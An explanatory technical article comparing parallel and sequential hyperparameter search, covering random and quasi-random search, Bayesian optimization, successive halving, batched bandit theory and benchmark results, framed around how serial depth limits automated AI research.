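# Parallel versus sequential hyperparameter search as evidence on the value of adaptive experiments

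## What hyperparameter search is and what the comparison measures

Hyperparameter search means looking for good values for the settings that a machine-learning system does not learn during training. Training adjusts a neural network's weights by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that lower the network's error. Someone has to set the hyperparameters before training starts or adjust them while it runs. In *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, Jamieson and Talwalkar (2026) list the depth and width of the network, the learning rate, the batch size and weight decay as examples, and say that a modern model can have dozens. No formula gives the right values in advance, so people or programs pick some values, train a model, check how well it does and try others.

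A hyperparameter search can try all its settings at once on many machines, or it can try them in steps, with the results of each step known before the next begins. Researchers have measured how much the steps are worth, which they have done for few other parts of AI research. The measurement matters because AI systems may soon do most of that research. Anyone with enough chips could then run a thousand copies of an AI researcher at the same time, which is called parallel AI labor. But an experiment whose design depends on another experiment's result has to wait for that result, however many copies are available. The length of the longest chain of such steps is the serial depth of the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, counts serial depth among the bottlenecks of automated AI research. If a search in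 one step does nearly as well as a search in fifty, copies can replace most of the waiting, at least in hyperparameter search.

### A running example

Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained a small language model, a 33-million-parameter version of Llama, 1,024 times on web text, each time with different hyperparameters. The six they varied included the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, and weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training. They drew the learning rate from between 0.00001 and 0.1, and weight decay from between 0.0001 and 1. Both ranges span four orders of magnitude, so they sampled on a logarithmic scale, which gives every factor of ten an equal share of the draws. On a linear scale, about nine in ten learning rates would have been above 0.01.

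A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values, such as a learning rate of 0.003 with a weight decay of 0.1. A trial is one training run of a configuration, together with its score. The score here is the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on, so lower is better. A second run of the same configuration, with different starting weights and the data in a different order, gets a slightly different score. A worker is one machine or group of chips that runs one trial at a time. A round is a set of trials that start together, before anyone knows any of their results.

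### Searches that need only one round

In a non-adaptive search, the experimenter chooses all the trials before seeing any results. Grid search, the simplest kind, tries every combination of the chosen values, so eight learning rates and eight weight decays make 64 trials. Random search draws each configuration independently. Quasi-random search uses a rule to spread the configurations evenly. Google's *Quasi-random search*, a page on tuning neural networks, likens it to a "jittered, shuffled grid search". Google also points out that running non-adaptive trials in parallel or in sequence makes no statistical difference to the outcome, since later trials don't depend on earlier ones.

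Grids waste trials when some hyperparameters barely affect the score. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) call this low effective dimension in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. The effective dimension is the number of hyperparameters, or combinations of them, that noticeably change the score, and it is usually smaller than the number people tune. Suppose that weight decay hardly matters in the running example. The 64 grid trials then test only eight learning rates, eight times each, while 64 random trials test 64 different ones. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a smaller example with nine trials, where only one hyperparameter matters and 5% of its range is good. A three-by-three grid has a probability of about 0.15 of testing a good value, while nine random draws have a probability of about 0.37.

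The same arithmetic gives the best-known rule of thumb about random search. Call a configuration good if it ranks in the best 5% of the space. One random draw misses the good region with probability 0.95, and 59 independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95^59, about 0.05. So 59 trials have a 95% chance of including at least one good configuration:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

If a good region fills a share p of the search space, k independent, uniformly random trials have a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^k of hitting it at least once, regardless of the number of hyperparameters. For a region that fills 5% of the space, 58 trials fall just short of a 95% chance and 59 exceed it. O'Reilly's *Hyperparameter Tuning*, a chapter from a practical guide, rounds the figure up to 60.

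However, the rule concerns only rank, so a configuration in the best 5% of the space may not score within 5% of the best possible score. The share of the space that a set of good configurations occupies also depends on the ranges searched. In the running example, the best 5% might consist of configurations with learning rates in a band about a factor of 3 wide (an eighth of the logarithmic range) and weight decays in a band about a factor of 40 wide (two-fifths of its logarithmic range). A less certain researcher who doubles the logarithmic range of learning rates halves that region's share to 2.5%, and then needs 119 trials for the same 95% chance of hitting it. Reaching the best 1% of a space with the same chance takes 299 trials.

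### Two ways to adapt

An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose which trials to start, continue or stop. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two forms, which it calls configuration selection and configuration evaluation.

Configuration selection means using past scores to choose which configuration to try next. A researcher who sets the learning rate to 0.1, sees training fail and lowers it to 0.001 is doing this by hand. Bayesian optimization automates the process by fitting a surrogate model, a statistical model that takes little compute and predicts the scores of untried configurations from past trials. It picks the next configuration by balancing a good predicted score against the chance to learn about a poorly explored area, then refits the surrogate when the new score arrives. In the standard version, each step requires a full training run because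 the surrogate is fitted only to final scores.

Configuration evaluation is a way of deciding which running trials should get more training. The configurations themselves can be chosen at random or by any other method. It relies on early stopping, which means ending a trial before training is complete because its partial results look poor. Jamieson and Talwalkar illustrate the gain with a budget of four full training runs. That budget covers four configurations without adaptation, but sixteen with successive halving, a method that repeatedly discards the worse half. All sixteen train for 1/16 of a full run, the best eight continue to 3/16, the best four to 7/16, and the best two to 15/16. Each of these four stages uses as much training as one full run. In this example, the best of the sixteen configurations reaches 93% accuracy, compared with 89% for the best of the four.

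With sixteen workers, that search takes slightly less time than a single training run. Early stopping therefore adapts without increasing the number of runs that must happen one after another, whereas Bayesian optimization adds one at every step. Population-based training also adapts within the time of one run. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017), weak trials copy the weights of stronger ones and continue with altered hyperparameters.

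### Equal trials, equal time or equal compute

The advantage of adaptive search depends on what the comparison holds equal, which could be the number of trials, the elapsed time or the total compute. The answers can differ widely, as a toy example shows. Suppose a trial of the small language model takes one hour on one worker, and a researcher runs 64 trials on one of three schedules.

| Schedule | Workers | Elapsed time | Total compute | Average number of results known when a trial starts |
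|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 1 | 64 hours | 64 worker-hours | 31.5 |
| 8 rounds of 8 | 8 | 8 hours | 64 worker-hours | 28 |
| All at once | 64 | 1 hour | 64 worker-hours | 0 |

With the same number of trials, the one-at-a-time schedule has the advantage. An ideal adaptive searcher cannot lose, since it could always ignore the results and draw at random, though a real program with a badly fitted surrogate can. But the last column suggests that the advantage over eight rounds may be small, because going from 64 steps to 8 loses little information on average, while going from 8 to 1 loses all of it. The number of results is a crude guide to their value, however, since the eight trials in a round cannot inform one another and a careless method will fill the round with nearly identical configurations. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes parallel versions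 of Bayesian optimization as saving time but tending to need more trials than the sequential original.

Even the all-at-once schedule is a respectable baseline. By the formula above, 64 random trials have a 96% chance of including one from the best 5% of the space, and at the median, the best of them ranks in the top 1.1%. To do better, adaptive search typically has to find a setting within that top 1.1%.

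If the elapsed time is instead fixed at eight hours, a single worker completes eight trials. Jamieson and Talwalkar note that Bayesian optimization spends roughly its first 10 to 20 trials on near-random sampling because the surrogate needs data, so here the time runs out before it begins to adapt. The best of eight random trials typically ranks in the top 8%. Sixty-four workers on random search finish 512 trials in the same eight hours, and their best typically ranks in the top 0.14%. Non-adaptive search does much better in this comparison, but it uses 64 times the hardware. With 64 workers, the adaptive method could run eight rounds of 64 trials. A comparison at equal time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many workers each side had. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the choice between parallel and sequential search as this same trade-off between computing resources and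 time, and O'Reilly likewise recommends random search for those who want a quick answer and can afford several machines.

Comparing search methods at equal compute is the same as comparing them at equal numbers of trials when every trial runs to the end and uses the same amount of compute. With early stopping, the two comparisons can give different results. Given sixteen configurations, successive halving can hardly improve on running all sixteen to the end, and it may discard one that starts slowly but would have won. It can do much better than complete runs if both methods instead get the compute of four complete runs.

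Idle machines are another reason that searches with the same number of trials can use different amounts of compute. If one trial in a round of eight takes two hours and the others take one, seven workers sit idle for an hour, which still costs money on a reserved cluster. Asynchronous search avoids this by giving each worker a new configuration as soon as that worker is free. It therefore has no distinct rounds, and with eight workers it chooses each new configuration without the results of up to seven trials that are still running. *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (2017) proves that, for the method it studies, the asynchronous version beats both the synchronous and the one-at-a-time versions under a time limit.

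*Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions* (2016) gives a simple formula for the tradeoff between time and compute. Suppose that one-at-a-time search needs N trials of T hours each to reach a given quality, and that a search running q trials per round needs N/β rounds. Running in parallel then cuts the elapsed time from TN to TN/β hours and changes the number of trials from N to qN/β. If β equals q, the parallel search uses no extra compute. If instead N = 64, T = 1, q = 8 and β = 4, the parallel search needs 16 rounds. It takes 16 hours instead of 64 but runs 128 trials instead of 64, so it is four times as fast and uses twice the compute. An experiment on parallel search in effect measures how far β falls below q as the number of trials per round grows.

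In practice, too, the ranking of schedules can depend on the measure used. *Performance Analysis of Sequential Experimental Design for Calibration in Parallel Computing Environments* (2024) compares batch sizes from 1 to 256 in a related task, fitting simulation models to data. Smaller batches reached the target accuracy with fewer simulations. But when choosing the next simulations took much longer than running them, full batches of 256 finished sooner because the program had to choose less often. Uneven running times favored small batches.

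### The random-search equivalent

All such results can be put in a common unit, the random-search equivalent, which is the number of random trials needed to match an adaptive search's result. Dividing it by the number of trials the adaptive search used gives an efficiency factor. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021), which analyzes a public contest, uses this measure. The contest organizers pooled 256 random searches on each problem, plotted average score against number of trials, and found where the curve reached each entry's score. The winning entry's 128 trials matched 15,512 random ones, a factor of 121.

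Such a factor does not translate directly into a better model. Lourie and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The loss surface is shaped like a bowl near the best configuration, so a configuration whose loss is within ε of the minimum must lie within a distance proportional to √ε of the best one in every direction that affects the loss. If the effective dimension is d, the share of the space containing such configurations shrinks as ε^(d/2), and the number of random trials needed to find one grows in inverse proportion. Ignoring the luck of individual runs, halving the remaining gap to the best possible loss takes about twice as many random trials when d is 2, and sixteen times as many when d is 8. The same gain in score can therefore correspond to a modest factor on one problem and a very large one on another.

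The factor also does not measure time. The contest entries took 16 rounds of 8 trials, while random search could run all 15,512 of its trials in one round with 15,512 workers. When the factor is small, a few extra workers can offset it. Jamieson and Talwalkar tested this by giving random search twice the speed, which a second worker can provide. Across 117 datasets, it then ranked ahead of the Bayesian methods that had beaten it at equal speed.

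## Theory: how many rounds a good search needs

Adaptive search can beat random search by a wide margin only where random search is slow, so it helps to know how fast random search improves as it nears the best configuration.

### What random search costs near the best configuration

A configuration's gap is the amount by which its loss exceeds the best achievable loss. The loss surface is flat at the best configuration, since any slope there would lead to something better. Near that point, the gap therefore grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, which produces the bowl shape described earlier. With d effective dimensions, the chance that a random trial has a gap below ε is then proportional to ε^(d/2).

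Write that chance as (ε/c)^(d/2), where the constant c depends on the steepness of the surface and the width of the search ranges. All n trials then miss with probability (1 − (ε/c)^(d/2))^n. Setting this to one half gives the gap of a typical search:

gap after n trials ≈ c × (0.69/n)^(2/d)

The gap shrinks as n^(−2/d). Making it ten times smaller takes about three times as many trials when d is 1, ten times as many when d is 2, a hundred times as many when d is 4 and a thousand times as many when d is 6.

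The evidence for this shape is good, though it comes from small models. Besides the language model of the running example, Lourie and colleagues used 1,024 random trials each of DeBERTaV3, a language model that they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and ResNet18, an image classifier. In all three cases the best scores followed the formula, with a term added for noise, and stayed inside the 95% confidence bands. The formula also held over much more of the space than the immediate neighborhood of the optimum: 44% of the trials for the language model, 57% for DeBERTaV3 and 34% for ResNet18. (The researchers judged by eye where the fit begins, so these shares are approximate.)

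The effective dimension was only 2 for ResNet18 and two other image networks, although seven hyperparameters varied, and only 1 for DeBERTaV3, where five varied. At d = 1, doubling the number of random trials cuts the gap to a quarter of its size. Extra workers help a lot on surfaces like these, which leaves less for adaptation to improve.

### The noise floor

Random variation between training runs limits what any search can find. Lourie and colleagues took eight ResNet18 configurations, ranging from very good to very bad, and trained each one 128 times with different random seeds, which control things like the starting weights and the order of the data. The error rate had a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points across seeds, except in the worse configurations, where it was larger.

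Suppose that d is 2 and c is 20 percentage points. After about 115 trials, the typical gap has also fallen to 0.12 points. After that, the trial with the lowest score is increasingly there because of a lucky seed. More trials keep lowering the best recorded score, but the configuration that produced it hardly improves.

A researcher can get below this floor by retraining the ten best configurations sixteen times each and comparing the averages, which cuts the noise to 0.03 points but takes 160 extra trials and one extra round. A surrogate model also reduces noise by averaging over neighboring trials. But an adaptive search chooses trials using the same noisy scores, so no method can improve the result much near the floor.

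### Regret and Gaussian process bandits

Most of the theory about rounds concerns bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a noisy payoff. The player's losses are called regret. Simple regret is how far the configuration the search finally recommends falls short of the best one. It is mostly what matters to someone tuning a model, since nobody has to use the bad models. Cumulative regret is the sum of the shortfalls over all the trials, which matters to a doctor comparing treatments because every patient on a poor treatment suffers. Unfortunately, most of the theorems about rounds concern cumulative regret.

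In a Gaussian process bandit, the options are points in a space, such as configurations, and the surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For each untried configuration, the model predicts a score and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. It needs a kernel, a formula for how closely the scores of two configurations should agree given the distance between them. The squared exponential kernel suits very smooth surfaces, and the Matérn kernel suits rougher ones. Once the kernel is fixed, the standard deviations depend on which configurations have been tried, not on their scores.

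Li and Scarlett (2022), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, used this property to design a search of T trials that needs only about log log T rounds. For common kernels, its cumulative regret is within logarithmic factors of the best that any search can guarantee, including one that waits for every single result. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with every configuration as a candidate.
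2. Set the size of the round to the square root of T times the size of the previous round. For the first round, this is √T.
3. Pick the candidate with the largest standard deviation, update the standard deviations as if that trial had run, and repeat until the round is full. This takes no scores, so all the trials can run at once.
4. When the scores arrive, fit the Gaussian process to this round alone and give each candidate an interval, its predicted score plus or minus a multiple of its standard deviation.
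5. Drop every candidate whose interval lies entirely below that of some other candidate, and begin the next round with the rest.

Step 4 ignores the earlier rounds because the proof relies on a tight confidence interval that is valid only if the noise in the scores did not influence the choice of trials. In Li and Scarlett's experiments, using all the data instead gave broadly similar regret.

For T = 10,000, the schedule comes to five rounds. The last two columns leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

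| Round | Trials | Largest gap among the candidates | Regret from the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3 | 3,163 | 0.032 | 100 |
| 4 | 5,625 | 0.018 | 100 |
| 5 | 112 | 0.013 | 1.5 |

After a round of N trials, the surviving candidates all have gaps of at most about 1/√N. The next round has √(TN) trials, so it adds at most about √(TN) × 1/√N = √T to the regret, regardless of N. As the candidates improve, the rounds can get longer without raising this bound. Their sizes grow as T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) and so on, with each round halving the distance between the exponent and 1. Round number log₂ log₂ T, rounded up, has at least T/2 trials, and one more round uses the rest. Squaring the budget from 10,000 to 100 million trials adds just one round.

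Li and Scarlett also worked out the regret for a number of rounds fixed in advance. With the squared exponential kernel, it grows as T^(2/3) for two rounds, T^(4/7) for three and T^(8/15) for four, compared with √T when rounds are unlimited. At T = 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 464 for two rounds, 193 for three and 136 for four, compared with 100 for unlimited rounds. A single round gives 10,000, so nearly all of the benefit comes from adding the second.

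Their experiments suggest the same conclusion, but they are small. They used two artificial surfaces with 2,500 candidates each, and 1,000 trials per search. Three, four and six rounds often gave similar results, though fewer rounds tended to do worse. A fully sequential method had the lowest regret. Rounds of equal size did much worse than rounds that grew over the search.

The number of rounds equals the waiting time only if there are enough workers to run every trial in a round at once. The fourth round above would need 5,625 workers. With 100 workers, the whole schedule takes as long as 102 consecutive trials, and the minimum for any method that runs 10,000 trials is 100.

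### Why fewer rounds are not enough

Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026) proved in *Batched Kernelized Bandits* that choosing the size of each round after seeing the earlier results hardly reduces the number of rounds needed in the worst case. Their proof uses surfaces that are flat except for one small bump in an unknown place. The lower the bump, the more trials it takes to detect. If a long round starts when only a few trials have finished, the bump can be too low for those trials to have detected, and most of the round's trials then miss it.

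A theorist can find the badly timed round in a schedule fixed in advance and choose the bump to suit it, but can't know beforehand which round that will be in an adaptive schedule. Ma and colleagues therefore built a separate family of surfaces for each round and showed that the average regret over all of them is high. For the squared exponential kernel, near-optimal regret requires log₂ log₂ T rounds to leading order, or 3.7 at T = 10,000.

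Rougher surfaces need fewer rounds, because a small round on them yields too little information to be worth waiting for. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν in d dimensions, the base of the outer logarithm rises from 2 to 2 + d/ν. With ν = 2.5 and d = 4, the figure at T = 10,000 drops to about 2.0.

### When only the final choice counts

For simple regret, the worst-case theory is even more favorable to parallel search, since one round is enough. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, studied a search that always tries the configuration whose predicted score has the largest standard deviation, then recommends the one with the best predicted score at the end. The observed scores don't affect the choice of trials, so a researcher could list all the trials in advance. The gap between the recommended configuration and the optimum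 still shrinks as fast as in the best possible adaptive search, up to logarithmic factors. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2023), in *Random Exploration in Bayesian Optimization*, proved that trials drawn at random also reach the optimal error rates, provided that the researcher uses a Gaussian process model to interpret the results.

The proofs of these theorems use the same flat surfaces with a hidden bump. A trial that misses the bump shows only that the bump isn't at that point, so no search can do better than cover the whole space, and a non-adaptive search covers it just as well as an adaptive one. In worst-case theory, giving up adaptivity loses little because the theory compares the two methods on the surfaces where past results are least informative.

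Both adaptive and non-adaptive search do badly in the worst case. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and d = 4, either one needs about 4,000 times as many trials to shrink the worst-case gap tenfold. Vakili and colleagues note that neither their proofs nor their experiments show that their method is better in practice.

Even for cumulative regret, worst-case results understate how many rounds are useful. Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* that, with a finite list of options, it takes on the order of log T rounds for T trials to match sequential search on each particular problem, easy ones included. Their regret bound includes a factor of T^(1/B) for B rounds. At T = 10,000, this factor is 6.3 with five rounds, 2.8 with nine and 2.0 with thirteen.

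### Surfaces that reward adaptation

Real loss surfaces have slopes, which a searcher can use to decide where to look next. *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations* (Wang, Balakrishnan and Singh, 2018) quantifies the advantage this gives adaptive search. If the share of the space with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^β, the advantage grows with β and is zero at β = 0. For a bowl-shaped surface in d dimensions, β is d/2, the same exponent that Lourie and colleagues found in real hyperparameter searches.

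On such a bowl, adaptive search shrinks the gap as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the number of dimensions d. Trials spread uniformly at random shrink it only as n^(−2/(4+d)). The table shows how many times as many trials each method needs to make the gap ten times smaller.

| Dimensions | Adaptive | Non-adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 316 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
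| 4 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 8 | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

These figures are worse than the n^(−2/d) rule predicts because they include noise, and the rule holds only while the gap is large compared with the noise. When the gap is smaller, a searcher has to average many trials to tell two good configurations apart, and an adaptive search can concentrate its trials in the small region where that matters. The advantage of adaptive search is moderate in one or two effective dimensions, where the measured searches fall, and very large in eight.

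The non-adaptive column also allows for small departures from the bowl shape. A researcher who knew the surface was exactly quadratic could fit a quadratic to all the random trials and find its lowest point far more efficiently, in one round. Lourie and colleagues suggest building their quadratic-plus-noise structure into the kernels of Bayesian optimization. Some of the apparent benefit of adaptation may therefore come from having a good model of the surface.

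Adaptation in this sense doesn't require many rounds either. Wang and colleagues' algorithm splits its n trials evenly into about log₂ n rounds. In each round, it samples uniformly from the remaining region, then discards the configurations that are clearly worse than the best. With 10,000 trials, that makes thirteen rounds of 769.

Feng, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Lipschitz Bandits with Batched Feedback*, reduced the number of rounds further for cumulative regret, assuming only a limit on how steep the surface is. Their algorithm divides the space into cubes, discards the poor ones after each round and cuts the rest into smaller cubes. It matches the best sequential rate with on the order of log log T rounds for T trials, and the rate is faster on surfaces with small good regions. In a two-dimensional test with 80,000 trials, it needed four rounds. Its schedule of cube sizes relied on knowing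 in advance how quickly the good region shrinks. Feng (2026), in *Dimension-Adaptive Batched Lipschitz Narrowing Without Knowing the Zooming Dimension*, removed that requirement by setting the next cube size from the number of cubes that survive. The log log T figure omits a factor that grows with the dimension. For 80,000 trials, Feng's guarantee allows up to ten rounds in two dimensions and up to twenty in six.

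*Adaptive Approximation of the Minimum of Brownian Motion* (2016) shows the starkest contrast between adaptive and non-adaptive search. It studies how to find the lowest point of a randomly wandering line from n measurements, for typical lines rather than the worst one. The error of the best non-adaptive method shrinks as n^(−1/2), while an adaptive method's error can shrink as any chosen negative power of n. Because the problem is one-dimensional and the measurements are exact, the result is more a limit on what adaptation could be worth than a forecast for neural networks.

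### What the theorems assume

All the results on rounds for continuous spaces assume that the smoothness of the surface is known. Ma and colleagues treat the kernel's parameters and the noise level as given, and Feng still needs a limit on the slope. Wang and colleagues think this requirement is probably unavoidable, because in general nobody can construct valid confidence intervals that adjust to an unknown smoothness. Assuming too smooth a surface makes the intervals too narrow, so the search may discard the best region in the first round and never return to it. Assuming too rough a surface makes the intervals so wide that the early rounds eliminate almost nothing.

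Li and Scarlett's experiments give some idea of how much this matters. They chose the width of the intervals by hand for each surface. When they used a standard formula instead, the ranking of the methods changed, and the fully sequential method did much worse on one surface. In practice, Bayesian optimization programs usually re-estimate the smoothness as scores come in, which is a use for extra rounds that the theorems don't cover.

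The theorems also assume a search space fixed at the start and compare a search's result with the best configuration inside that space. If the best learning rate lies above the upper limit, no number of trials within the limits will find it. But a researcher will see the best scores cluster near the limit, and can fix the problem by running a second round with a wider range. For someone tuning an unfamiliar model, that second round could easily be worth more than the rounds in the theorems.

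The regret bound can also be too loose to be useful at realistic values of T. For the squared exponential kernel, it is roughly √(T × (log T)^d), leaving out constants. At T = 10,000 this comes to about 920 in two dimensions, 8,500 in four and 78,000 in six. If every trial had a gap of 1, the regret would be only 10,000, so the bound is uninformative in six dimensions. Most hyperparameter searches also have far fewer than 10,000 trials. With 64 trials, the schedule gives rounds of 8, 23 and 33, and eight noisy scores are probably too few to safely eliminate much of a six-dimensional space. The theorems also treat each trial as a single measurement, whereas successive halving, which uses partial results, has its own theorem.

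The last assumption is that a configuration's average score stays the same throughout the search. Esfandiari and colleagues showed that if payoffs can change arbitrarily over time, optimal regret takes at least on the order of √(T/K) rounds for T trials and K options, which is about 50 for 10,000 trials and four options. A search meets the assumption if the model and dataset are frozen, but not if the team changes the data or architecture halfway through.

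## Benchmarks of grid search, random search and Bayesian optimization

In benchmarks on real models, random search needed from less than 2 to 121 times as many trials as adaptive search to perform equally well. Differences in the benchmarks' problems, algorithms and scoring rules each account for part of this range.

### Grids against random trials

Bergstra and Bengio illustrate the weakness of grids by comparing a three-by-three grid with nine random trials when only one of the two hyperparameters affects the score. If that hyperparameter ranges from 0 to 1 and its best value is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the nearest of the grid's three values is 0.083 away on average, and the nearest of the nine random values is 0.055 away. Nine evenly spaced values would reduce the distance to 0.028, so random search achieves only about half of the possible improvement over the grid.

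Bergstra and Bengio's main experiment used a 2007 benchmark in which Hugo Larochelle and colleagues had tuned neural networks by grid search on eight sets of small images, such as handwritten digits on cluttered backgrounds. The grid searches averaged 100 trials per dataset. Bergstra and Bengio ran 256 random trials on each dataset, then divided them into smaller searches to see how the best result depended on the number of trials. Random searches of 8 trials over the same seven hyperparameters matched or beat the grid searches.

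Another experiment used a larger search space that included ways of preprocessing the images, many of them harmful. In that space, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, but searches of 64 or more trials found better models than the smaller space contained.

To find out why so few trials were enough, they fitted a Gaussian process to the scores and measured how sensitive it was to each hyperparameter. Between one and four of the seven mattered, depending on the dataset. The learning rate always mattered, while the penalty on large weights was important for some datasets and the number of hidden units for others. A researcher therefore can't make grid search practical by dropping the unimportant hyperparameters in advance. Even a grid with four values for each of four hyperparameters takes 256 trials, and those four might not be the ones that matter on a new dataset.

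Random search often needed only two trials to reach a reasonable result on the datasets with one or two effective dimensions, but it needed at least eight on those with three or four. On the plain handwritten digits, searches of four or eight trials often did as well as much larger ones, which left little room for an adaptive method to improve.

Bergstra and Bengio also compared random search with adaptive search by human experts. Larochelle's team had tuned deep belief networks, an early type of deep network with up to 32 hyperparameters, by running small grids and using the results to choose the next grid by hand. They averaged 41 trials per dataset. Random search with 128 trials found a worse model than theirs on three datasets, an equally good model on four and a better model on one. Each expert trial was thus worth about three random trials, or slightly more. This figure may overstate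 the benefit of adaptation, because the experts also used what they had learned from earlier datasets, and Bergstra and Bengio's scoring method slightly underestimated random search.

### Better ways to run a single round

Random trials leave gaps in the search space that quasi-random search can fill. Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017) recommend a variant of the Halton sequence in *Critical Hyper-Parameters*. The Halton sequence places trial number k along the first axis by writing k in binary and reversing its digits after the binary point. Trials 1 to 7 land at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8, so each splits one of the largest remaining gaps. The second axis uses the same method in base 3, the third in base 5, and so on through the prime numbers.

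Bousquet and colleagues prefer a design that spaces the trials evenly on one axis, scrambles the digits of the coordinates on the others, and shifts all the trials by the same random amount. Each scrambled axis uses a different prime as the base for its digits, and the tenth prime is already 29. An axis looks evenly covered only once the number of trials exceeds its base, so the important hyperparameters should get the small bases. For language models and image classifiers, they report that the design found suitable hyperparameters in far fewer runs than random search.

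A simulation by Bergstra and Bengio suggests a smaller gain. They hid a target that filled 1% of a three- or five-dimensional space and counted how often each design hit it. With 100 trials, random search succeeds 63% of the time. A Sobol sequence, which is similar to Halton's, beat random search by a few percentage points in searches of 100 to 300 trials. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the trials evenly along each axis separately, did no better than random search.

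Cauwet, Couprie and colleagues (2019), in *Fully Parallel Hyperparameter Search*, proved that designs of this kind improve on random search only by a constant factor. The distance from the optimum to the nearest of n trials can't shrink faster than n^(−1/d) in the worst case, and random trials already achieve that rate. (Squaring it gives the n^(−2/d) rule for the gap.)

They found that changing which parts of the space get the most trials helped more. Suppose there are 100 hyperparameters, the best value of each follows a standard normal distribution, and the loss is the squared distance from the best configuration. A trial in the middle of the space has an average loss of 100. A trial drawn from the same normal distribution has an average loss of 200, because its own variance adds to that of the optimum. Even the best of ten thousand such draws is usually worse than the middle. A good design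 therefore draws its trials from a narrower distribution than that of the optimum.

In artificial tests with 25 or more dimensions, these recentered designs performed best at every budget from 30 to 300,000 trials. In three dimensions, no design won consistently, and plain random search was best at the largest budget. At the effective dimensions Bergstra and Bengio measured, the gain from recentering would probably be small. Still, benchmarks that compare adaptive methods with plain random search somewhat overstate the value of adaptation, because plain random search isn't the best single-round method.

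### How Bayesian optimization picks a trial

*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, published in 2011, applied Bayesian optimization to neural networks and deep belief networks. Its methods choose the next trial by expected improvement, a rule best known from a 1998 paper by Jones, Schonlau and Welch.

Suppose that lower scores are better and the best score so far is b. For an untried configuration, the surrogate model predicts a score of μ with a standard deviation of σ. If the trial turns out worse than b, the researcher keeps the old best, so the improvement is zero, not negative. Averaging over the possible scores gives

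EI = (b − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (b − μ)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first term favors configurations with good predicted scores, and the second favors those whose predicted scores are uncertain.

As an example, take the small language model again and tune only its learning rate. Three trials have finished, with (invented) losses of 3.9 at a learning rate of 0.0001, 3.6 at 0.001 and 4.2 at 0.1. The surrogate is a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. Before any trials, it predicts a loss of 4.0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its kernel gives the losses at two learning rates a correlation of 0.61 if the rates are a factor of 10 apart, and 0.14 if they are a factor of 100 apart. Fitting it to the three results gives these predictions:

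| Learning rate | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4.08 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 0.0003 | 3.72 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 0.003 | 3.65 | 0.10 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 3.84 | 0.16 | 0.005 |

For a learning rate of 0.003, z is −0.050/0.103 ≈ −0.49, and the expected improvement is −0.050 × 0.314 + 0.103 × 0.355 ≈ 0.021. That is the highest of the four, so 0.003 is the next trial, even though its predicted loss is slightly worse than the best loss so far. A learning rate of 0.0003 has a better predicted loss than 0.01 but a lower expected improvement, because it lies between two nearby finished trials and its actual loss is unlikely to differ much from the prediction.

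Other programs use different surrogates. Spearmint uses a Gaussian process, and SMAC uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. TPE, one of the methods from the 2011 paper, estimates where good and poor configurations tend to lie, then searches where good ones are relatively common.

### Two results that seem to conflict

In the *Hyperband* study by Li and colleagues, random search at twice the speed outranked two Bayesian optimization methods, SMAC and TPE, across 117 classification datasets. Each search could choose among 15 types of classifier and 18 preprocessing methods, with 110 hyperparameters in all. It had one hour per dataset and at most six minutes per configuration. The researchers ran every search 20 times, ranked the methods on each dataset by average error and then averaged the ranks.

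Jamieson and Talwalkar, who were among the study's authors, put the number of trials per search at 200 to more than 400, which should have been plenty for a surrogate to learn from. (It varied a lot: random search got through 600 configurations on some datasets and only dozens on others.)

The 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge, which had 16 rounds of 8 trials and whose winner reached a factor of 121, had very different results. According to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*, the organizers tested programs from 65 teams on 60 problems the teams had never seen. Each problem combined a model, such as a decision tree or a random forest, with a dataset and a measure of error. A score of 0 corresponds to the median result of a single random trial, and 100 to the best result anyone had found on the problem.

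| Entry | Score, averaging runs by mean | Score, averaging runs by median | Random-search equivalent | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab (1st) | 93.5 | 99.2 | 15,512 | 121 |
| NVIDIA RAPIDS.AI (2nd) | 92.9 | 98.6 | 12,089 | 94 |
| TuRBO | 88.9 | 98.9 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| Scikit-Optimize | 88.1 | 96.1 | 2,114 | 16.5 |
| hyperopt | 82.4 | 93.5 | 477 | 3.7 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 88.7 | 128 | 1 |

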